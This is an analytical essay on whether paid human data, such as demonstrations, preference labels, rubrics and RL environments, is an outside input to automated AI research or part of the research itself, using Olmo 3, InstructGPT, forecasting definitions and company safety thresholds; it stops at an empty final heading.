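# Human-written text and human feedback as remaining inputs to automated AI research and development

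## How human-made data enters the training of a language model

AI systems now do much of the work of building better AI systems, including writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. The resulting models still learn from material that people wrote, demonstrated, graded or chose, and developers pay for much of it. Can AI research and development count as fully automated while models depend on this material?

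Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It includes generating or collecting datasets in the design of experiments, along with writing and debugging code. By this definition, an engineer who assembles a dataset is doing research, but most of the people whose writing ends up in it are not, and many of them do not know they contributed.

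Human data is anything that people wrote, recorded, labelled or judged and that a developer then uses to train a model. Its form changes a great deal between the first stage of training and the last. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, is a useful example because its training is documented and its data is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage, and the team released the data along with the models. The larger version has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Because it is small next to the leading companies' models and the team relied heavily on datasets that others had already published, training a commercial model probably takes more new human work than Olmo 3 did.

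### Text for pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering out spam, adult content, non-English text and documents of unusual length left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the final mix, 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from computer code on GitHub. Mathematical web pages, research papers and Wikipedia make up the rest.

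Hardly any of the people who wrote the text wrote it for a language model, but a few people worked on the collection more deliberately. Annotators helped decide which kinds of PDF to exclude, such as bank statements, and a language model then applied rules based on their decisions to all the PDFs. The filter that scored web pages for quality was trained partly on ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations by users of the forum Reddit, as examples of good text.

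After pretraining, the team trained the models in a much shorter stage, called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens it had selected or generated to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. This stage added less than 2% to the amount of text used to train the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters, but the model's score on the team's set of mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8. The number of tokens in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much the dataset matters.

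### Demonstrations and preference labels

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers correct this by fine-tuning, a further round of training on demonstrations, which are examples that people write for the model to imitate. The classic case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors using a screening test and assembled demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, the requests that a user types. The contractors also compared the model's answers, and a later stage of training used those comparisons. After training on some tens of thousands of human examples in all, a version with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that the contractors preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion,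 on the kind of request that OpenAI's customers sent.

Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons step by step before it answers, went through the same stage with about 2.25 million examples. Other language models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers. People supplied some of the questions. About 76,000 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and 6,600 come from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. A third of the examples are mathematics problems, many repeated up to sixteen times with different solutions. The version built for ordinary chat uses more data from real users. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the chat version's recipe, lists 302,406 WildChat examples among 2.1 million. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the same change across the field, from InstructGPT's 13,000 human demonstrations to millions of examples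 that mix human and machine writing.

To write a demonstration, an annotator has to produce good work, but to give a preference label, a judgement of which of two outputs is better, they only have to recognise it. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Nobody can write down a formula for a good goldfish poem, and Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data stands in for a goal that developers cannot define exactly.

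To turn labels into a training signal, developers fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score r. The most common kind, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes its name from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical treatment of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

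Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If output A scores 1 point higher than the other, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), so A is preferred 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises this to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the network's scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible under the formula. If every annotator prefers A, the gap keeps widening, but if 73 in 100 do, it settles close to 1. The scores therefore also reflect how much annotators disagreed.

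Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of outputs on 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of four outputs yields six pairs. Once the reward model was trained, the last stage needed no new labels. The language model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) made high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model trained on a limited amount of human judgement could therefore grade any number of new outputs. Ouyang and colleagues say that this judgement was mostly their contractors' and their own. They also checked the results with labellers who had produced none of the training data, who favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labellers who had.

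The corresponding stage of Olmo 3 Think used 200,000 prompts and no human preference labels. For each prompt, the team took one answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and counted the larger model's answer as the better one. They then used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model directly from the pairs, without a reward model.

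### Tasks, automatic checks and rubrics

When a program can check an answer, reinforcement learning can use the result of the check as the score, which is called a verifiable reward. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the method as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based verifier. For mathematics, the Olmo verifier compares the model's answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs a set of tests, and for instructions, it checks each constraint in the prompt. Many of these checks depend on people to set the problem and work out the reference answer. One of the Olmo sources, for example, consists of college-level questions and answers that subject experts wrote for examinations.

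This kind of training needs a steady supply of new tasks because of how it scores attempts. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt counts for its own score minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed, every attempt counts zero and the model learns nothing. Ettinger and colleagues therefore removed tasks that the 7-billion-parameter model already solved in more than 62.5% of trial attempts. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar rule and keeps only prompts on which some attempts succeed and others fail. As the model improves, it solves more of the tasks every time, and the developer has to find harder ones.

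Training a model on tasks that take many steps requires an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace or task with a built-in score. A typical software environment contains a copy of a program, a description of a bug, and tests that pass once the bug is fixed. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* draws its prompts from 14 environments, including ones for tool use, code generation, software engineering and search. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, writes in its essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that start-ups such as Mechanize build environments out of real software. In these environments, the original programmers' work provides both the task and the standard for scoring the model's solution.

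No program can check a legal memo or a travel plan in this way. For such tasks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preference labels and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an output. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), six specialists wrote rubrics, three in travel planning and three in research and academic writing. Their handbook required each item to make a single assertion that a grader could verify independently, with an explicit condition for passing. For example, a travel plan might pass an item only if it includes a place to sleep for every night of the trip. The grader can be a language model, which lets a developer use a page of expert writing to score as many outputs as they like.

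Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote, usually starting from some human material. To prepare Olmo 3 for long documents, for instance, the team took academic papers, used a statistical measure to pick out the most prominent terms in each section, and had an earlier Olmo model write questions and exercises about those terms. AI feedback is a model's judgement of an output, used in place of a person's. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning for open-ended chat, a Qwen model scored each response between 0 and 1. In both cases people may have contributed indirectly, by writing the papers or the text on which the Qwen model was trained.

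### Test sets and traces of use

Developers use test sets to make decisions about training, though they don't train the model on them. To choose a data mix, the Olmo team trained small models on the candidate mixes and compared them on 43 tasks. Even models too small to answer the questions properly were useful for comparison, because the team could measure how well they predicted reference answers, many of them written by people. Some of the tests, such as the American mathematics competition AIME, were originally exams for students. The team deleted training examples that overlapped with test questions, since a high score means little if the model has already seen the answers. They also dropped tests that had become too easy and added harder ones. Before choosing a final version, the team asked each candidate model a series of questions and judged the replies by feel, which they call a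 "vibe test".

Ordinary use of a language model produces human data as a by-product. For the first InstructGPT models, contractors had to write the prompts themselves, because customers seldom typed instructions into the older GPT-3. Once customers could try an early version, their requests supplied most of the prompts. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 describes a wider range of data from use, including chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, conversations on which a user has pressed a feedback button such as a thumbs-up, and data from the staff's own use of unreleased models. A user who corrects a faulty answer in effect labels it without anyone having to commission the label.

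Commercial developers disclose far less than Ai2. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that the first statements OpenAI and Anthropic published under California's training-data law name no specific datasets. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 describes the data only in broad categories, as more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images from web crawling, public datasets, licensed and other private collections, physical texts and synthetic data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, states that the company engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Paid human judgement is therefore still used in making a leading model, but neither document states how much.

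### Stock, flow and commissioned data

Training can depend on the stock of human data, which is what exists at a given date, or on the flow, which is what people produce after that date. Olmo 3's pretraining used a stock that ended well before the model's release in late 2025. Its web pages stop at 31 December 2024 and its Wikipedia text dates from March 2023, so pretraining could have gone ahead unchanged if everyone had stopped writing on 1 January 2025.

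Claude Opus 5 was trained on much newer material. Anthropic's crawler collected pages for it from March 2024 until July 2026, the month of its release. This shows that the company uses newly published text, but not how much the model needs it. Recent pages are the obvious source for recent events, but older text already covers grammar, algebra and the older programming languages. A model can therefore depend almost entirely on human-written text while needing very little that is new.

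Commissioned data is human data that a developer pays people to produce for training or testing. InstructGPT's demonstrations are an example, whereas web pages and examination papers would exist without any AI company. Whether data was commissioned is separate from whether it belongs to the stock of existing data or the flow of new data. The InstructGPT demonstrations date from 2022 or earlier and are now part of the stock, which OpenAI can reuse without further human labour. A news article from this morning is part of the flow, although no developer ordered it. The commissioned part of the flow matters most for the question of automation, because a developer has looked at everything already available and decided to pay for more.

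### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought credits the researcher Herbie Bradley with dividing data shortages into shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A shortage of quantity means that the developer needs more of a kind of data it already has, such as Wikipedia articles or coding environments of the same difficulty. A shortage of quality means that the data teaches the right skill at too low a standard. Adding step-by-step expert solutions to hard mathematics problems would help, as would removing poor examples. A shortage of coverage means that the skill is missing from the data. Forethought's example is a dataset that contains many finished financial models in Excel but doesn't show how an analyst builds one. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

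The Olmo figures show that training data can be plentiful in one domain and scarce in another. The team had 8.1 trillion tokens of cleaned web text and used a little over half. It had only 137 billion tokens of educational code and 34 billion of good mathematical web pages, so it used the code about three times over, for 409 billion tokens of the mix, and the mathematics more than four times over, for 152 billion. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that the returns from repetition fall rapidly after a handful of passes. Forethought suspects a gap in the data for automating AI research, because code is abundant but much less data demonstrates good research taste.

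These shortages matter less when models have higher sample efficiency, meaning they need less data to reach a given level of skill. Developers can raise sample efficiency by changing the design of the network. Ai2 (2026) reported in March that Olmo Hybrid, which replaces part of the standard architecture, matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens. According to Forethought, current models still need much more data than a person does to learn a new skill. If a model could learn financial modelling from as few examples as a junior analyst sees, developers would need to commission much less data.

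## The view that human data is an outside input to automated research

On one view, human data is something an AI company buys from outside, like chips or electricity. Nobody counts the people who design the chips or run the power stations among the company's researchers. Lawyers who write demonstrations and annotators who label preferences would likewise be suppliers, so a company could fully automate its research and still pay them. Much of the support for this view comes from how researchers define full automation. Their tests are about what would happen if a company's human researchers left, and they don't require anyone else to leave.

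### Tests that remove the researchers

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, proposes one such test on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Under her test, AI research and development is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its "members of technical staff", the usual job title for its researchers and engineers, and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the 25% threshold "pretty arbitrary", and a smaller one would make the milestone harder to reach.

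She also describes three milestones that apply to any sector of the economy. To compare them, let F be the rate of progress when people and AI work together, A the rate with AI alone, and H the rate with people alone.

- Adequacy comes when A first rises above zero, so that machines can make some progress without people, however slowly.
- Parity comes when A overtakes H, so that removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people.
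- Supremacy comes when A exceeds F, so that people only get in the way. Chess has reached this point, since a human partner adds nothing to a chess computer except expense.

In these terms, the staff-removal test requires A to be more than 75% of F, which Cotra places somewhat beyond parity.

Farming has not reached even adequacy. Cotra estimates that yields would fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but by 100% without people, because the machines would stand idle. Similarly, AI can do most of the work in a laboratory that would still stop without its staff. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's statement that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. This figure measures what agents do alongside people, so it leaves A unknown. When Cotra wrote her post, she thought that agents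 left to themselves would probably get stuck and that progress would probably stop within weeks.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines full automation as AI that can substitute for any remote research and development worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), also from Forethought, defines it numerically, as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A company with 1,000 researchers would get 30,000 artificial ones with the same average ability as the people they replaced.

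Tom Davidson uses a lower bar in Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks. He defines AI–human parity as the point at which a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers, who could use no AI developed after 2020. This is Cotra's comparison of A with H, applied to one company and with a fixed cutoff date for the technology people may use. Davidson guesses that people and AI together might then progress ten times as fast as people alone. If so, H and A are each 1 and F is 10, and a company at parity would be far from passing the staff-removal test, because firing its researchers would slow it by 90%.

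These definitions leave open what happens to the people who supply data. After the mass firing in Cotra's test, the company would still have contracts with data vendors and a finance department to pay them. Davidson and Houlden's definition is about replacing "every human researcher", which would not ordinarily include a retired banker who records demonstrations at home. Davidson expects people to keep supplying data after parity. He writes that human experts can contribute to demonstrations, tests, rubrics and RL environments until people become obsolete, which he thinks will happen fairly deep into the rapid progress that follows parity.

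Cotra separates AI research from AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI systems. She doesn't say which side data work falls on. If it belongs to production, AI research could reach supremacy while people were still needed to produce data, just as it could while they were still needed in chip factories.

### An input that sets the pace

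Davidson and Houlden's mathematical model shows how an input can limit research without being part of it. In the model, better software comes from research effort R, which combines two inputs:

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L is cognitive labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, b and c are constants, and α is the weight on labour. Once AI has taken over the research, L grows in step with the quality of the software, while the authors hold C fixed. Whether progress then speeds up depends on

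r = λα / β

where λ reflects how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel, and β how quickly improvements become harder to find. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

The model has no term for human data. It includes data in software, alongside algorithms and fine-tuning, so better data appears as a result of research, and the people who make it don't appear. If a fixed supply of human data were a third input and took a fifth of labour's weight, α would fall by a fifth, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.96, and each doubling would take slightly longer than the last. AI would still be doing all the research, so someone who holds the outside-input view can accept this result. Fixed computing power also holds back progress in the model, and that isn't taken to mean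 the research is only partly automated.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

The leading companies define automated research in their own safety policies because it could produce dangerous models faster than people can respond. Anthropic (2026) clarified its threshold in April, in version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and had not revised it as of version 3.3 in May, according to its change log. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has two for machine learning research.

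| Company | Threshold | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI R&D | AI doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one |
| OpenAI | High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical ("fully automated AI R&D") | Either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or an improvement the size of a model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
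| Google | Acceleration level 1 | Use of the model in AI development has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google | Automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost |

OpenAI's thresholds may change soon. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied it to a new model on 1 September. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both research thresholds as not reached.

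None of the five conditions mentions training data or the people who make it. This omission hardly matters for a superhuman research-scientist agent, which is judged by whether it can do the research, regardless of how many people helped to train it.

Treating human data as an outside input matters more for thresholds based on the speed of progress. Suppose a company's models improve twice as fast as before, in a year when it also tripled its spending on expert demonstrations. Anthropic's condition concerns acceleration caused by AI, so the company would have to work out how much of the gain came from the demonstrations. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post about the Critical level, criticizes OpenAI for having no working definition of a generational improvement and no way to compare one release with another. Without such a measure, the company could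 hardly separate gains due to AI research from gains due to newly bought data.

Google's automation threshold is the only one under which human data could count against a model, because it requires "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". If an AI team needed twice as much commissioned data as the human team it replaced, a strict accounting would include the extra cost. But the condition concerns only total cost, so an AI team that bought the same data at the same price would meet it.

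The purpose of the thresholds supports the outside-input view. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes two dangers of automated AI research: people would lose their ability to understand and control the work, and they would have less time to react to its results. An annotator who compares pairs of answers for a few hours a week learns very little about the research those comparisons serve. A company that had 10,000 annotators but no human researchers would have lost nearly all the oversight its researchers had provided. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists two relevant company goals, which are to build an automated AI researcher and to find ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. Paying people for labels would do little to meet the second goal.

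The argument is weaker when the danger is speed. If models still need new human work at every step, the time people take to produce it limits how fast the company can move. A regulator might therefore want to know about data suppliers even after agreeing that the research itself is automated.

### The same supply for both teams

Suppose a company tests its AI agents by sending its researchers home and cancelling its data contracts on the same day. If progress slows, the company can't tell which change caused the slowdown. A proper test would make only one of these changes at a time.

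This leads to an argument from symmetry, since human researchers also depend on data that other people make. OpenAI's InstructGPT team, for example, could not have trained its reward model without its contractors, but it would be odd to say that the team didn't do its own research. If human researchers can buy data and still be credited with doing their own research, AI researchers should be too. A fair comparison would give a human team and an AI team the same data vendors, budget and computing power, and compare their progress.

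Davidson's definition of parity fits this argument well, though it contains nothing about vendors. The human team may not use AI developed after 2020, so it can't have a modern language model write synthetic data or grade outputs. It would probably need to commission more human work than the AI team does. Requiring the AI team to manage without human data would set a standard that the human team couldn't come close to meeting.

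Equal supply is hard to arrange because the two teams may work at very different speeds. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that software progress would initially run eight times as fast as in 2020–2024 once AI had replaced the researchers. If each step of progress needed as much new human data as before, a year's supply would have to arrive in six and a half weeks. If the company gave the AI team the human team's yearly allowance, the agents might spend most of their time waiting. If it gave them the same allowance for each step, they could go faster, but only if vendors could find eight times as many people.

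The AI team may also need human data to learn new methods, which a human researcher can learn from a paper and some practice. Forethought points out that today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers and pieces of code. If people had to write a similar amount about every new method before the agents could use it, they would be doing some of the agents' learning for them. Giving both teams as much human data as the agents need would hide this help. It would be fairer to give both teams only as much as the human team needs, and to fail the agents if they fell behind. Whether they would fall behind depends on how much new human data automated research will need, and Davidson expects that amount to decline as AI learns more efficiently.

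### AI as the customer

The argument from symmetry relies on data arriving ready for use, as electricity does, but commissioned data seldom does. Someone had to screen the InstructGPT contractors and write the handbook for the *ARISE-RL* specialists. If the AI team can't do such work, it won't get the same data even from the same vendors.

The outside-input view holds only if AI takes over the customer's part of the transaction. Suppose a model builds poor financial forecasts. An AI researcher would study the failures and trace them to a shortage of examples of analysts at work. It would write a brief for former bankers, order 50 recordings as a trial, reject the careless ones, train a small model on the rest and measure whether the forecasts improved. If they did, it would order 5,000 more. The bankers would supply skill that the company lacks, while the AI would decide what to buy and why,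 and judge whether it had worked.

Parts of this process already exist. Toner and colleagues report that companies use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, work that would once have needed human judgement. An employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about 1,000 RL environments, far more than he could have built himself. He still directed the tools, however, and his account doesn't establish how good the environments were.

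Forethought expects AI to take on more of this work, and argues that AI research is a favourable case because an AI company has full access to its own workplace, where its AI researchers will work. When an agent handles an experiment badly, other agents can examine what went wrong, then write demonstrations, tests, rubrics or environments to correct it. To do the same for the work of a hospital or law firm, the company would first have to obtain the records.

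*I think I agree with this?*, an online discussion of how much AI progress comes from better data, takes the idea further. Companies already have a pipeline that trains models on one new kind of task after another, and the discussion describes this pipeline as itself being automated. One could treat the whole automated corporation as a single learner, which might pick up new skills faster than a person, even if it needs far more data. In this picture, the bankers are like the teachers and textbooks a human researcher learns from.

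The weak point in this view is that the AI may not be able to check the data. A company buys expert data mostly where its models are poor, and a model that can't build a sound financial forecast may not recognise one either. Judging work is often easier than producing it, though, and the AI can also ask a second banker to review the first one's recordings, or test whether training on them raises a score. But the score is only as good as the test, and in fields without automatic checks, people usually wrote the reference answers. If someone at the company has to judge the experts' work, that person is doing research, and the company hasn't replaced all its researchers.

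Human researchers face a milder form of the same problem. A machine learning engineer who commissions legal memos can't judge them as a lawyer would, and has to rely on other lawyers. So an AI customer doesn't need to be an expert in everything it buys, but it does need to notice its suppliers' errors about as reliably as the engineer does. The definitions alone can't establish that an AI can do this, which is harder than placing an order.

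### Moving the work to a contractor

This view assumes that researchers can be distinguished from suppliers. If the only difference is who employs them, a company can change the result of the test by changing its contracts.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 technical staff, 200 of whom design RL environments. If it fired all 1,000, its progress would slow by 40%, so it fails Cotra's test. The company then transfers the 200 designers to a contractor, where they go on building the same environments for it. Firing the remaining 800 technical staff would now slow progress by only 20%, so the company passes, even though its AI has not improved. A company that transferred all 1,000 could pass without using any AI.

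Several published definitions are open to this relabelling. Google's automation threshold covers "any team of researchers at Google", and an earlier version of Anthropic's policy referred to the work of an entry-level, remote-only "Researcher at Anthropic". Under both, moving people to another employer could change whose work the AI has to match. Forethought's phrase about remote workers "at companies" on the frontier has the same problem, since a contractor's environment designer may work remotely for a frontier company without being employed there. Thresholds based on the speed of progress avoid this problem, because the designer's environments improve the models just as much whoever employs the designer, but they don't show whether the research is fully automated.

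The natural reply is that the test should depend on the kind of work, whoever the employer is. Cotra already reasons this way about whole sectors. To judge whether AI research has reached adequacy, she imagines that something prevents all humans from doing "any AI research or engineering work", which would stop the 200 designers wherever they worked. Counting the designers again returns the invented company's slowdown to 40%, and the company fails the test under either contract.

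The reply works, but anyone who gives it has to say what kind of work counts as research, and the existing definitions are broad. Toner and colleagues define AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and they explicitly include collecting data. Their list of a research engineer's tasks includes building simulation environments and generating datasets. They treat hiring, fundraising and buying hardware as separate from this core, but they don't separate out data work. Chan and colleagues' definition is just as broad on this point. Under either definition, the environment designers are doing research, and perhaps many of the people who fill the datasets are too.

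A defender of the outside-input view can narrow it by distinguishing researchers from suppliers. On this version, people do research when they decide what a model should learn or how training should score it, and they act as suppliers when they apply an ordinary skill to a request that someone else designed. Suppliers would include a banker who records herself building a forecast, an annotator who picks the better of two poems, and a Reddit user who once explained inflation to a stranger. The designer of an RL environment would count as a researcher, regardless of who employs them, because they choose the task and the rule for success.

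Rubric writers are hard to classify as either outside suppliers or participants in the research. A specialist who decides that a travel plan fails unless it provides a bed for every night is using ordinary knowledge of travel, but that criterion also becomes part of the reward used to train the model. The specialist's share of the decision depends on the brief. If an AI chose the task, proposed the criteria and asked only for corrections, the specialist is close to a supplier. The company has bought some of its research design from outside if the specialist started from scratch.

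Once the defender accepts that the kind of work determines what counts as research, they can no longer claim that paid human data is an outside input simply because the company buys it. Environment design then counts as research, as do much rubric writing and the choice of what data to order. Outside inputs still include text that people wrote for other reasons, traces of ordinary use, and labels or demonstrations made to a specification, provided that AI can write the specification and check the results. To show that it had automated its research, a company would have to find out what the people working under its vendor contracts decide.

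## The view that paid data work is part of AI research and must be automated too

The opposing view counts both deciding what data to make and making it as AI research. On this view, the loop of AI systems building better AI systems is not closed as long as a company has to pay people to write, demonstrate or grade something before its next model can improve. A banker who records herself building a forecast is therefore part of the process that the company says it has automated, even if an AI wrote her instructions.

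The argument starts from definitions of research based on activities rather than job titles. Chan and colleagues use "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI to carry out parts of the research pipeline. At the far end of their scale, teams of artificial researchers carry out all of it. Their list of activities includes generating or collecting datasets, so if people still do some of that work, AI isn't yet carrying out the whole pipeline.

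Chan and colleagues discuss how AI could take over each stage of research, and under the design of experiments they point to the growing importance of synthetic data. If a model that writes training examples is automating part of the research, then a person who writes the same examples is doing research too. Someone who regards human data as an outside input could reply that a researcher collects a dataset by ordering it, so an AI that places the order has done the job. The wording about collecting datasets allows this reading, but it would be odd to count writing examples as research only when a machine does it.

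Most of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would not cover the people who make data. Their headcount metric covers AI researchers at the leading companies. Their time-tracking metric covers the same researchers, and its suggested categories include debugging code and attending meetings but not producing data. A company could therefore report that its researchers had fallen to a handful while 5,000 experts at a vendor worked full time on its next model.

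### Better data as a source of progress

How much this omission matters depends on how much of AI progress comes from data. Anson Ho addresses this question in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter post for the research organisation Epoch AI. He defines software progress as a fall in the compute, or amount of calculation, needed to train a model to a given level of capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. His best guess is that software improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, a developer could match this year's model next year with a tenth of the compute.

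Ho finds this rate hard to explain by algorithms alone. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Yet the two networks have broadly similar designs. One explanation, which Ho credits to the researcher Beren Millidge, is that most of the gain came from data. Developers used to train models on raw web pages but now use heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well.

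Ho considers the effects of synthetic data and distillation the best evidence for this explanation. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also does little to explain how the world's best model improves, since there is no better model for it to learn from.

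The rival explanation is that a few algorithmic changes become more valuable as training runs grow. Ho describes experiments in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations, roughly the size of the largest training runs in the study's data, gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. If this is right, much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas comes from using more compute on two or three old ones. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the 20,000 figure depends on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude.

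Ho thinks both explanations are partly right but isn't sure that either fits the numbers. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress, which is evidence against the data explanation. He points out in its favour that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

Suppose that software improves tenfold a year and that data and algorithms contribute equally. Because the two gains multiply, each is a factor of about 3.2. An AI team that fully automated the work on algorithms but could not improve the data would improve software only about 3.2-fold a year. That is half the previous rate in orders of magnitude, but it would count as full automation if AI research were defined to exclude data work.

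Ho's evidence is stronger for data work in general than for paid human data. Filtering web pages, choosing a data mix and generating synthetic text all improve data, and engineers or models do most of this work. Ho's evidence includes the revenue of Surge AI, a company that sells human data, and the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data, including RL environments. He doesn't estimate how much of the improvement came from paid experts, who could account for most of it or very little.

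He does write that if better data drives progress, AI might set off a rapid feedback loop just by building better RL environments, with no need for ever larger training runs. He doesn't know how far this could go. But if progress did come mainly from environments, building them would be a large part of AI research, and a company that still needed people to build them would not have automated that part.

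### Capital share

One of Chan and colleagues' metrics does register the data bill. It is the capital share of AI research spending:

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100%

The total includes labour, compute and other costs. As AI takes over people's work, a company should spend less on salaries and more on the computers that run the AI, so compute's share of the total should rise.

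Moving staff to a contractor can change the result of the staff-removal test, but it wouldn't raise the capital share, because their pay would only move from "labour" to "other costs" within the same total.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the metric has weaknesses. The capital share also rises if a company starts larger training runs, pays more for its chips or wastes computing time. If a company that spends $20 billion on compute and $4 billion on everything else doubles its compute budget, its capital share rises from 83% to 91%, even though AI hasn't taken over anyone's work.

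A second limitation, which matters more for human data, is that the formula counts all spending on compute as spending on machines, although people build the machines. In a footnote, Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure, the network-adjusted capital share, which they credit to the economist Philip Trammell. It would measure how far a process such as AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain.

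Trammell is one of the team behind Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of economic indicators last updated in July 2026. The tracker defines the measure by following a dollar spent on a product. Part of the dollar pays the seller's workers, part goes to the owners of its buildings, machines and shares, and the rest buys supplies. The suppliers divide their part in the same way, as do their own suppliers. The network-adjusted share is the portion that ends up with capital after every such division. For product i, one can write it as

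s_i = k_i + Σ_j a_ij × s_j

where k_i is the fraction of the price that goes to the seller's own capital, a_ij is the fraction spent on supplies of type j, and s_j is the network-adjusted share of those supplies. Imagine a server that sells for $100. The seller pays $20 in wages, $30 to capital and $50 for parts, and the price of the parts divides equally between wages and capital. The server's share is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 55%.

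A share of 100% would mean that machines could make more machines with no paid human work at any stage. The tracker shows no movement towards this. The share for electronics manufacturing is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any sector is below a peak it reached earlier in the century. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell put the figure for US computer and electronic products at around 50%. "There's a sense in which nothing has yet been completely automated," he said. But he expects the share to reach 100% eventually for at least some goods, and thinks this would be a change in kind.

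### An invented laboratory

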